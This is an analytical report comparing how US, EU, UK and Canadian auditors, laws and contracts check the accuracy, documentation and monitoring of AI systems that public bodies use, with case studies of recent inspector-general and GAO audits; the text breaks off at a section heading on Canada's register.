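An auditor starts with criteria, the written requirements the agency is supposed to meet. The auditor finds out what the agency did, looks for the cause of any gap and describes its effect. The agency usually sees a draft and can reply before the final report comes out.

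The Agriculture Department's inspector general followed this pattern in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, published in May 2026. The inspectors took their criteria from federal information security law, the law that requires AI inventories, the department's own regulations and OMB's memo M-25-21. Between July 2025 and March 2026 they interviewed staff of the chief information officer, read policies and compared the department's 82 operational AI uses with its database of security records. They worked remotely and did not list running any of the AI among their methods.

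GAO's framework of key practices for AI covers design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring. GAO used 11 of these practices to check a Homeland Security tool that detects personal information. According to OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*, the department had fully implemented four, partly implemented five and not implemented two.

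An agency's own policy can be stricter than OMB's rules. The IRS policy on AI governance calls for processes to "measure, monitor, and evaluate" how well its high-impact AI performs over time. Unlike OMB's rules, the policy has no exception for when testing isn't feasible, so an auditor could hold the IRS to this duty even where a vendor makes testing difficult.

Auditors sometimes try the AI themselves. In the audit of the IRS's collection chat, they followed the chatbot's menus and typed in search terms. The IRS's inspector general, TIGTA (2025), also set out to determine how effective the agency's AI models were at choosing tax returns for examination. Veterans Affairs' inspectors did not go as far, but they did read the prompts that clinicians had shared.

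Auditors have good reasons to rely on documents. An agency can't easily dispute that an authorization is missing, and an auditor doesn't need a data scientist to find that out. But judging whether a summary of a medical file is right takes someone who knows medical files.

An agency can pass an audit of its documents while its AI gets worse. At the benefits agency whose summarizing tool fell from 94.0% accuracy to 90.4% after an update, an auditor who asked only for the impact assessment, the test plan and the security authorization would find all three and miss the decline. Comparing the last two sets of test results would reveal it within minutes. Checking those results independently would take one person roughly two weeks, a small part of an inspection that, like Agriculture's, involves about nine months of fieldwork.

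### What auditors can get from a vendor

Auditors have much broader access to the agency than to its vendors. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives inspectors general access to their agency's records. It also lets them subpoena documents from companies and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Most inspectors general cannot compel a company's employees to testify.

GAO has a separate right to examine contractors' records that directly pertain to a contract. Congress requires agencies to include this right in most larger negotiated contracts. The standard terms for commercial products have traditionally added that the vendor doesn't have to create or keep any record it would not otherwise have.

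An auditor could obtain a vendor's existing test results, its log of updates or its emails about a fault. But if the vendor never tested its model on disability files, the auditor could not get results for them.

These powers also don't include a general right to run tests on a vendor's model. An auditor would normally have to use the agency's account, under its contract, so an agency that didn't get testing rights has also limited what its auditors can do. GSA's new clause for language models gives the government as a whole the right to run automated assessments, so an inspector general could probably ask the contracting officer to use it on the auditors' behalf.

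Auditors seem to have seldom used their powers over vendors to examine AI. The Agriculture inspectors, for example, interviewed only officials in the chief information officer's office. A subpoena is slow and adversarial, so it suits investigations of suspected fraud better than routine audits. As a result, auditors usually learn about a vendor's system from officials who may not have been able to examine it themselves.

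### When nobody made the check

USDA regulations require an authorization to operate for every IT system, including cloud services and other contractor-provided systems. USDA OIG found that 73 of the 82 AI uses had no authorization before they went into operation and no entry in the security database. Two of the other nine lacked the required documents, so seven uses, about 9%, had a complete record.

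Some of the 73 may be features of larger systems that are already authorized. If so, officials should have been able to name those systems, and the department did not make this argument when it accepted the finding.

The finding affects monitoring because the department has to keep checking authorized systems for new risks, and a system outside the process may never get those checks. Authorization covers security, not accuracy, so the finding does not show that the 73 systems gave wrong answers. The inspectors reported a risk of data breaches and damage to the department's reputation, but no actual breach.

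The inspectors then picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested the AI might be high-impact, and asked for the analysis behind each classification. The chief information officer's office had not "performed or documented" the required reviews. Because the inspectors chose the eight by judgment, not at random, the result may not hold for the other 74. But without those reviews, nobody could tell which of the department's uses OMB required it to monitor.

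The Agriculture Department had met four of the seven requirements of M-25-21 that the inspectors examined. It had appointed a chief AI officer and published a compliance plan, a strategy and an inventory. It had not updated its policies, written one for generative AI or put the minimum practices in place. A small team at headquarters can do the four it met, but the minimum practices need work from every office that uses high-impact AI. The inspectors could not confirm that the inventory was complete, because the department relied on offices to report their own uses once a year.

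The Small Business Administration's inspector general found similar gaps in September 2026. The agency had not finished an AI strategy, convened its AI governance board or set up a process to identify high-impact uses (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

In January the agency signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The pilot was not in the agency's inventory, which came out in March. The inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact, but managers said it was not, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

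The inspector general seems to have the better argument. OMB presumes that detecting fraud in federal benefits is high-impact, and a government loan for struggling businesses is close to a benefit. The agency could reply that a flag is only a lead, and that an investigator examines each loan before anyone acts. The strength of that reply would depend on how thoroughly investigators examine the loans and how many they have to review, and that number could be large. Smith (2026) reported in July, in *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud*, that the agency had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers in its wider crackdown on pandemic fraud, but she did not say how many the software had flagged.

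The high-impact classification matters even for a pilot, because the chief AI officer still has to certify and track high-impact pilots. An agency that denies its pilot is high-impact has no reason to do either. The inspector general's objection is valuable because few others outside an agency can question a classification before someone is harmed.

OMB's AI rules leave out much of what the Defense Department does, so GAO's October 2026 report examined how the department applied its own principles for "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy.

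GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI use. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the answers:

- Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
- Four said that no requirement for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles.

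The three who did not know whether anyone would monitor their system are the most worrying, because an office that can't answer that question probably hasn't given anyone the job. The seven positive answers are only weak evidence of monitoring, since the survey recorded what officials expected rather than what they later did. GAO warned that the ten selected cases can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026. Officials thought the real total was probably higher.

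In a January 2025 report, Homeland Security's inspector general examined AI governance across the department. The department had appointed a chief AI officer and issued guidance, but it had never written a plan to carry out its 2020 AI strategy. The inspector general also wanted stronger checks that AI uses complied with privacy and civil rights requirements, and made 20 recommendations. A department-wide review can explain why monitoring is patchy, but it can't show a program office whether its own system works.

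### When nobody kept a record

*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes a September 2026 audit of high-impact AI at the IRS by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. Program managers and data scientists told the auditors that they had checked the quality of the data their models used and whether it suited the purpose, but only one of five uses had documents describing the tests.

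If the auditors had drawn the five at random from a much larger group, the true share with documents could be anywhere from about 4% to 62%. That range is wide, but the finding is still serious because the auditors had only the staff's word that anyone had checked the other four.

A check without a record also has little value for monitoring, because it leaves analysts no baseline for judging whether the data has gotten worse. IRS officials acknowledged to TIGTA that better records would make checks more repeatable and probably improve decisions about risk.

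Homeland Security had not implemented two practices for its tool that detects personal information. It had not documented where the data behind the tool came from, though someone may know the source without having written it down. Officials told GAO that they also had not assessed whether the data were reliable, so the assessment itself was missing, not just a record of it.

Auditors don't always distinguish between reviews that never happened and reviews that nobody recorded. When the Agriculture inspectors wrote that officials had not "performed or documented" their reviews, either could be true. The difference matters because an office that tested its system but kept no records can fix the problem with a form and a rule about who fills it in, while an office that never tested its system has to find people, test cases and money.

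### When the vendor's terms prevent the check

Auditors rarely document cases in which an agency wanted to test a system but could not. The clearest examples come from GAO's study of AI purchases. One is the FEMA planning tool, whose contract gave staff no right to require testing after the award. GAO found these cases because it was examining contracts. An auditor who starts from the AI inventory or the security database would see only that the agency had no test results.

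The Agriculture inspectors did not count the uses the department had bought separately from those its staff had built. Their report therefore can't show whether records were missing more often for vendors' systems, or whether a vendor had ever refused to supply one. Agencies' own records may not help either, because a program office that knows its contract has no testing clause may never ask, leaving no refusal for an auditor to find.

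When an agency loses access to data, auditors can also mistake this for carelessness. For example, the vendor of the IRS's collection chat had limited the system's reports to the last 18 months. If the auditors hadn't asked about the older data, they might have concluded that the IRS had thrown it away.

An auditor could find these cases by asking each program office what its contract lets it test, what it has asked the vendor for, and what the vendor replied. Collecting the answers for a handful of systems would take an afternoon. The auditor could also use them to decide whether the recommendation should go to the program office or to the contracting officer.

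### The audits side by side

| Department or agency | What auditors checked | What was missing | Bought or built | Reply and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture (inspector general, May 2026) | 82 operational uses, and the classification of eight | Authorizations for 73 uses, reviews of the eight, and AI policies | Not counted separately | Agreed to all four recommendations, with dates from June to December 2026 |
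| IRS (TIGTA, September 2026) | Records for five uses | Testing documents for four | Contractors have a part in about 80% of all IRS uses | Agreed; impact assessments due by November 2026 |
| Small Business Administration (inspector general, September 2026) | Progress on OMB's AI requirements | Finished strategy, active governance board, and a process to identify high-impact uses | The disputed fraud pilot is Palantir's | Agreed to all six recommendations, which stay open until it shows evidence |
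| Defense (GAO, October 2026) | Survey on ten uses, and the offices that oversee Responsible AI | Certainty about monitoring for three uses, and a charter for the coordinating council | Both, across the department | Agreed to both recommendations, with no completion date |
| Homeland Security (inspector general, January 2025) | Governance across the department | A plan to carry out the AI strategy, and stronger compliance checks | Both, across the department | Agreed to all 20 recommendations |

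The figures in the table can't be used to rank the agencies because the auditors checked different things at different times. Agriculture's 73 of 82 covers every operational use on its list but only one security requirement, while the IRS figure covers five uses and a different kind of record. The Agriculture inspectors used the 2024 inventory because the 2025 one did not come out until January 2026, so some of the 82 uses had probably changed or ended by the time the inspectors published their report.

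### How good are the agencies' explanations?

The Agriculture inspectors blamed the department for putting AI use ahead of the controls. The rules were new, which partly excuses this. Fieldwork ended in March 2026, just before OMB's deadline for the minimum practices, and the deadline for updating policies had passed only in December. But the department's regulation on authorizations dates from 2014. If officials had followed it, the systems would have had security files regardless of OMB's AI rules.

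The IRS has lost many of the people who would do this work. *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, November 2026) reported TIGTA's view that the cuts happened quickly and that many experienced employees left. Total headcount is still in line with past levels, so the IRS has mostly lost experience. The cuts to the AI governance team, which GAO had already reported, were especially deep.

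Staff losses explain why the IRS would struggle to reconstruct old checks. They explain less well why staff made no record of the checks when they ran them, since writing down a test adds little work. According to TIGTA, officials "did not prioritize" documenting or standardizing the checks. The IRS also told the auditors that it had already carried out their data quality recommendations, which suggests that it could do so without the people it had lost.

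The Small Business Administration said it had concentrated on IT infrastructure, cloud computing and network reliability, which would make advanced tools possible later. SBA OIG's yearly information security audit did find the agency below the baseline for effective controls in nine of ten areas, and the agency's continuous security monitoring had got worse. But adding a pilot to an inventory doesn't require a new network, and the agency did not wait for better systems before adopting AI. In July it expanded its work with Palantir while it still had no process for identifying high-impact uses.

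The Defense Department's Responsible AI council, which coordinates among the department's many parts, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials cited other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials from four parts of the department had problems during that time that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning what others did while it was building its own governance.

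The Pentagon's Responsible AI office was also short-staffed. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that it had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. That is one person for every 126 reported AI uses, although the department's individual parts do much of the work. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganization.

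Reorganizations and hiring are the department's own choices, though, and its leaders have made clear that they want speed. The January 2026 strategy that GAO describes calls for an "AI first" force and new timelines for developing AI. It also defines Responsible AI as using models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Future auditors who take their criteria from that definition may check a vendor's usage policy instead of the system's accuracy.

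### From agreement to action

All five agencies in the table agreed to everything their auditors recommended, but auditors distinguish between agreeing to a recommendation and carrying it out. The Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* defines a recommendation as "resolved" once managers agree to carry it out or propose an action that would deal with the problem. It is "closed" only after the inspector general has verified the correction. So when the Small Business Administration "resolved" its six recommendations, it had promised to act on them.

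Auditors can't force an agency to keep its promises. GAO asked Congress to consider directing the Defense Department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI issues. The IRS said it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, about seven months after OMB's deadline. Under M-25-21, it should have stopped using any system that had neither an assessment nor a waiver when that deadline passed.

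The Department of Agriculture said it would use a checklist for all IT purchases to confirm that each AI use is in the inventory and has an impact determination. It would also review already authorized systems when AI is added to them, which should catch features that a vendor introduces in an update. But it plans a new risk assessment only when a product has no existing one, such as a FedRAMP authorization. Since FedRAMP examines only security, a vendor's product could pass this step without anyone checking its answers. The department was also exploring a contract for outside testing of AI products, but had not set a date as of March 2026.

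To close the four recommendations, the department has to send its chief financial officer the new template, regulation, checklist and procedures, and evidence that it has reviewed its policies. It could do all of this without authorizing any of the 73 uses. To find out whether the new procedures work, the inspectors could return to the same list a year later and count how many of the uses still in operation have an authorization and a recent test result.

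## Access set by law in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, entitles buyers of high-risk AI to some information whatever their contracts say. A US agency that signed a weak contract, by contrast, has few other rights over its vendor. The Act also divides monitoring between the company that supplies a system and the organization that uses it. Most of these duties don't apply until December 2027.

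Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organization that uses it, such as a city or a ministry. High-risk AI is either part of a product that already has EU safety rules, such as a medical device, or intended for one of a list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, policing, border control and deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits.

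In the EU, the provider first decides whether a system is high-risk, whereas in the US the agency decides whether a use is high-impact. The provider can conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a person's assessment. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. The provider must then document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act and dropped the summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry. The public can therefore see which exception a provider relies on but not why it thinks the exception applies. National regulators can still ask for the full assessment.

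### What the provider must supply

The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes the current Act online with a page for each article. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what the provider must put in its instructions for use. These are the closest thing to a test report that a deployer gets by right. They must cover:

- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy the provider measured and expects, the metrics it used, and known circumstances that could change the result
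- known circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- changes to the system that the provider planned before the sale
- how people should oversee the system
- maintenance, including software updates

The provider has to describe the system's performance for particular groups of people, and the data behind it, only "when appropriate".

The system must also be able to keep logs automatically throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these logs to help the provider and deployer monitor the system and identify risks. The Act specifies the logs' exact contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

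For other systems, the provider has more freedom over what to log and may leave out what the deployer most needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss breakdowns in how people delegate work to AI and oversee it. For example, a log might show that at 10:14 a tool recommended refusing a claim, but not whether the caseworker read the file before agreeing.

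After the sale, the European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether the system still complies. The data can come from deployers or other sources.

The provider's monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation it writes for regulators and certifiers, and deployers have no general right to see the plan or its results. If the provider finds that the system breaks the AI Act's requirements, it must correct, disable or withdraw the system and, where applicable, inform deployers.

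### What the public body must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. A city that deploys a system must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

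The city must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". Unlike the US duty, this one has no exception for monitoring that isn't feasible, but it depends on a document the provider wrote.

If the city has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the regulator. A serious incident can include a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a tool that unlawfully discriminated against disabled applicants could qualify.

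The European rule for when an agency must stop using an AI system is better than the American one, which depends on whether the agency has followed the seven minimum practices. A European city must stop if the system poses a danger, even if the city's paperwork is in order.

Before first using a listed high-risk system, a public body must also assess the likely effect on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires it to describe how and how often it will use the system, whom this could affect, the specific risks, and what it will do if harm occurs. It sends the results to the regulator and updates the assessment when the facts change. The duty also covers private organizations that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* links these services to areas such as education, healthcare and housing. A city therefore can't avoid the assessment by paying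 a contractor to process its benefits.

Public authorities must register their use of a listed system in the EU database, under the European Commission's *Article 49*. They may not use a system that the provider has failed to register. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires the authority's entry to link to the provider's entry and summarize the impact assessments. The link would solve a problem in the US inventory, where many entries don't identify the vendor.

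The provider's entry must include the instructions for use, so a city can read them before it buys. This doesn't apply to police and border systems, which go in a closed section of the database without their instructions. Neither entry has a field for monitoring results.

### A city's benefits tool

Suppose a city buys a tool that recommends whether to grant housing support. The provider runs it on its own servers, and the city handles 20,000 applications a year.

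The instructions might state that the tool agreed with experienced caseworkers on 95% of test cases and is unreliable for applicants with income from abroad. The city then has to check those applications more closely and monitor whether the tool performs as described. It should also compare its applicants with the people the provider designed the tool for.

The city's access to the logs is less certain. The city must keep logs for at least six months only if they are under its control, and here they may be on the provider's servers. The provider must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, but the Act doesn't clearly entitle the city to a copy.

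The city can't see the model, the full technical documentation, the results for individual test cases or the complaints of other cities. These articles also don't require the provider to announce an ordinary update.

An overall accuracy figure can also hide low accuracy for one group. At 95%, the tool would get 1,000 of the 20,000 applications wrong. If 2,000 of the applicants are self-employed and the tool is right about only 80% of them, they account for 400 of the errors, and accuracy for everyone else is 96.7%. The provider could leave this out of the instructions if it didn't consider separate figures for self-employed people "appropriate", but the city could still find it by checking a sample. If staff checked 100 of those applications and the tool was right on 80, its true accuracy for the group would probably be between about 71% and 87%, well below 95%.

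Testing for ethnic or health-related bias is harder because EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health. Since July 2026 the Omnibus has allowed deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be enough. Other parties must not have access to the data. The city therefore can't send the provider a test set labelled by ethnicity. It could run the cases itself and compare the results with labels that it keeps, but it has no duty to do so.

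If the city used a general chatbot to judge applications, it would probably become the provider in law, with all of a provider's duties, because it would have given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The chatbot company would then have to give the city more than an ordinary deployer gets, including information about known failure modes and technical access for testing. The company is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Most companies have an obvious reason to put that in their terms, so the city could have a provider's duties without getting this information or access.

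### The dates, and systems already in use

The Act's main high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers the rules on classification, logs, instructions, deployers' duties and impact assessments. It doesn't cover the articles on registration and the provider's monitoring, which are in other parts of the Act. But those articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems don't apply yet, so the articles presumably have little effect for now.

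A system that was on the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the provider first sold that type and model, not on when a particular city bought it. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, when providers and deployers must comply even if the design has not changed.

A city could therefore buy an unchanged older product in 2028 and wait two more years for the rights that come with a new one. The exemption also gives providers a reason to describe a change as minor. Replacing the model inside a benefits tool should count as a significant change to the design, but a provider may disagree.

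### Are public bodies ready?

There seems to be no Europe-wide survey of how well public bodies have prepared. The best evidence is indirect and mostly concerns the institutions around them. The Omnibus attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national authorities responsible for the Act. As a result, a city that found a dangerous fault in 2026 might have had no working regulator to report it to.

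The EU database is also unfinished. A test version that the European Commission put online listed 22 deployments in August 2026, including "VisionAI 3000" from a deployer called "TestPTS". Public bodies don't yet have to register, so these entries show only that the Commission is building the database.

Guidance may come late too. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for providers' monitoring plans, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must now also write guidelines on deployers' duties, but it has no deadline for doing so. The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff, so organizations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, only to take measures to support that understanding.

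### What the model clauses add

A city that wants more than the Act gives it can copy a set of standard contract terms. An EU group of public buyers produced the first version in September 2023, and Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* reported an update in March 2025. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a full version for high-risk AI, a light one for other AI, and a commentary. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) goes well beyond the Act:

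| | AI Act | High-risk model clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Available to regulators and certifiers | The supplier hands it to the buyer on delivery, with test reports |
| Accuracy | The provider states the level it measured | The contract sets the level the system must reach |
| Logs | Each side keeps those it controls for at least six months | The supplier keeps those it controls for the whole contract, then hands them over; live access is optional |
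| Audit | Regulators can investigate | The buyer can audit once a year, or after a substantial modification |
| Training and test data | Some information, when appropriate | The buyer can use and obtain the data, unless the contract excludes this |
| Explaining a decision | The deployer must explain the system's role to the person affected | Optional: the supplier must help, if necessary with the source code |

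The buyer's audit right is the strongest addition. The supplier must provide information, let auditors interview its staff and give them access to its premises. If the auditors find a breach, the buyer sets a deadline for correcting it, and a supplier that misses it is in default. The buyer pays the auditor and normally the supplier's reasonable costs, but does not reimburse the supplier if the audit finds a breach. The buyer may also publish the audit's conclusions.

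The clauses take effect when the parties sign, so a city can have these rights before December 2027. It can also use the clauses for software that doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI. However, the Commission describes the document as work in progress and not its official position, and suppliers don't have to accept it.

The clauses are weaker on testing and version changes. A buyer can require the supplier to test the system in the buyer's environment before delivery. But the clauses don't expressly let the buyer run its own held-out test set every few months, which OMB tells US agencies to arrange. They also don't entitle the buyer to notice of every update. The supplier must update the technical documentation after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose.

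After the update that cut the summarizing tool's accuracy from 94.0% to 90.4%, the tool would still comply with a contract that required 90%, and the supplier might not have to report the decline. If the contract required 92%, the supplier would be in breach and would have to correct the shortfall. The annex where the parties write the required accuracy is blank in the template, and how well a buyer fills it in could matter more than most of the standard text.

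### Dependence on the provider's disclosures

A serious objection to the Act's approach is that a deployer can watch only for what the provider chooses to disclose. The provider writes the instructions on which the city must base its monitoring, and decides, at least at first, whether it is appropriate to report separate results for different groups. The city's impact assessment must take the provider's information into account, and in similar cases the city may rely on an assessment the provider has already made. For most sensitive uses on the Act's current list, including benefits, the provider also checks its own compliance before the sale, and only biometric systems can need an outside certifier.

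The Act requires a provider's instructions to be "complete" and "correct", and to include the overall accuracy figure and the known circumstances that affect it. Regulators can demand the documentation behind the instructions. Under the Omnibus, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get documents through the regulator when they need them for their work. For benefits tools, the instructions will also be public, so researchers and other cities can compare them with how the tools work in practice.

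Providers also protect themselves by disclosing weaknesses, because a city that ignores a listed limitation breaks its own duty to follow the instructions. Cities may therefore get long lists of generic warnings more often than no warnings, and will have to work out which ones matter.

The objection still holds for faults the provider doesn't know about. A provider can't disclose that its tool misjudges self-employed applicants in one city if it never tested the tool on people like them. The city would have to find this out itself. The Act doesn't stop it from testing more than the instructions suggest, but it doesn't expressly give it the right to do so, and the provider's terms of service could restrict such testing.

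### What law and contracts each provide

The Act helps most when a public body has little bargaining power. A small town is entitled to the same instructions as a national ministry. The duties also cover free tools, which a city may get without negotiating any terms. If the provider breaks the rules, a regulator can investigate and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also requires a city to suspend a dangerous tool, which a contract with the vendor wouldn't normally do.

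A contract can cover the city's own cases, for example by setting an accuracy level for self-employed applicants. It can also require notice of every update, let the city run its own tests and withhold payment when the tool fails them, and cover systems that the provider doesn't class as high-risk. The city can enforce these terms itself, whereas under the Act it can complain to a regulator but can't make the regulator act.

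## Registers and audits in other countries

For now the Dutch, British, Canadian and Australian governments rely mostly on AI rules they wrote for themselves, as the United States does. The EU's AI Act will not bind Dutch public bodies that use high-risk systems until December 2027, and it does not govern how British, Canadian or Australian public bodies use AI. Each of the four governments publishes some record of its AI and has an audit office that has examined the subject. They differ more on whether a public body must monitor a system after buying it and whether it must secure access from the vendor.

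### The United Kingdom

Central government departments in the UK must use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences a decision affecting the public, or that interacts directly with the public. The *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* defines "algorithmic tool" to include products that a department buys from a company.

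The British test resembles the broader one US agencies applied before 2025. A tool that ranks tips or summarizes a claimant's file is therefore more likely to need a record in Britain than a high-impact label in the United States. A chatbot that the public uses needs a record even if it makes no decisions.

Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* explains that each British record has a plain-language tier for the public and a detailed tier for experts. The detailed tier has fields for the supplier's name and role, the model's version and performance, and how the department maintains the tool. The US inventory has no field for the version. A reader could compare two editions of a British record and notice that a vendor had replaced the model, provided the vendor had told the department and the department had updated the record.

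The number of records grew slowly at first. In its March 2025 report *Use of AI in Government*, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinizes public spending, counted only 33 records as of January 2025, almost a year after the government announced that they would be compulsory for departments. The government then promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish a record for every in-scope tool departments had identified by March 2025. It kept the promise, and the total reached 125 by the spring of 2026, according to the *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

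The promise did not cover public bodies attached to departments or tools adopted after March 2025. It also covered only tools that departments had identified, so a department could meet the target without publishing a record of a tool it had overlooked. Police forces are not central departments, so the requirement would not have applied to Essex Police's face recognition cameras.

A record describes a tool but doesn't require anyone to test it. British departments have plenty of official guidance on monitoring AI, but they seem to have no binding government-wide rule that requires it, as the third minimum practice in OMB's M-25-21 does in the United States. The closest equivalent for purchased systems is the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025. Under the Act, for most contracts worth more than £5 million, a public body must set at least three performance indicators, measure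 the supplier against them at least once a year and publish the result.

This duty could be useful, because US agencies rate their contractors too but don't publish the ratings. However, the buyer chooses the indicators. A department that bought a summarizing tool could publish the share of summaries that included every essential fact, or the number of hours the service was available. Many AI purchases also cost less than £5 million.

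The transparency standard also does not give a department the right to test a vendor's model. Access depends on the contract or on a regulator with its own powers, such as the data protection regulator that audited Essex Police.

British auditors have mostly examined how widely government uses AI and how well it is organized to do so. The National Audit Office surveyed public bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Of the 87 that answered, 37% had deployed AI, typically in one or two uses, and 21% had a strategy for it. The Public Accounts Committee added that the government had no systematic way to collect lessons from pilots, a complaint similar to GAO's about American purchases. Neither the audit office nor the committee measured how often a particular system was wrong.

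### Canada's directive and its scoring system

Canada has the strictest written rules of the four. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments and covers systems developed or bought since April 2020. The government has amended it three times, most recently in June 2025.

The directive applies to any system that a department uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client, including technology that only assists an official's judgment. Examples of administrative decisions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* include assessing benefit applications and the information that supports them, and launching an investigation into someone's conduct. The summarizing tool in the earlier example would probably fall under the directive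 even if caseworkers also read the full file. Software that picks out loans for fraud investigators, which the US Small Business Administration argued was not high-impact, would probably fall under it too.

Before launch, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the level. These were the main consequences in the 2023 version of the directive:

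| Level | Score | Final decision | Expert review before launch | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system may decide alone | None | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | The system may decide alone | At least one expert | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | A person must decide | At least two experts | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | A person must decide | At least two experts | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

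A benefits tool that scored 95 points for risk, or 56% of the maximum, would be at Level III. If the department had at least 60 points for safeguards, the risk score would fall to about 81, or 48%, and the tool would drop to Level II, where a person would not have to make the final decision.

The score depends on the department's own answers, even though it looks more objective than an official's opinion on whether an output is "a principal basis" for a decision. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which is a particular problem for purchased systems. The rule is sensible for questions about safeguards, because an unknown safeguard earns little or no credit. But on questions about risk, a department that can't find out how a vendor trained its model may get a lower risk score than one whose vendor admitted a problem. A few points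 can change a system's level, since a system with 88 points is at Level III and one with 84 is at Level II.

### Monitoring and access under the Canadian rules

Departments must monitor outcomes on a schedule at every level, including Level I, but the directive doesn't set an interval or a method for measuring them. It requires the department to publish information on how effective and efficient the system is, which M-25-21 does not.

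The 2025 amendments were partly meant to strengthen testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have departments test for accuracy as well as bias before launch, though the final wording may differ. Departments would also record complaints, unexpected impacts and staff overrides of the system, which they can do without the vendor's help, and use those records to correct problems.

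For proprietary software, the government must retain "the right to access and test automated decision systems", including every released version. It may also authorize outside experts to review and audit them. This is the clearest general rule on vendor access among the four countries, but it requires access only when a specific audit, investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case makes it necessary.

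A department could use this right if a claimant sued or an auditor asked why a tool had refused certain applications. Access to old versions would be especially useful then, because the department could rerun the disputed cases on the version that handled them. It is much less clear that the right covers a routine quarterly test on 500 held-out cases, so a department that wants one should write it into the contract separately.

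The 2023 text also required vendors to give the department all released versions of their software. A company that runs a language model on its own servers would be very unlikely to do that. The 2024 draft would require departments to obtain and safeguard all released versions of the components they use, including proprietary ones, so the same problem remains.

There seems to be no public case of a department using the access right against a vendor, and the nearest evidence suggests that the right is limited. The instructions for the assessment tool, dated October 2025, advise departments to consult lawyers about trade secrets and any licence terms that may limit their ability to access and test proprietary systems. Departments would have less need for this legal advice if every contract reserved the right, as the directive requires. Departments that break the directive face measures under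 the Financial Administration Act, but the directive does not specify a penalty for a contract without an access clause.

### Canada's register and audits

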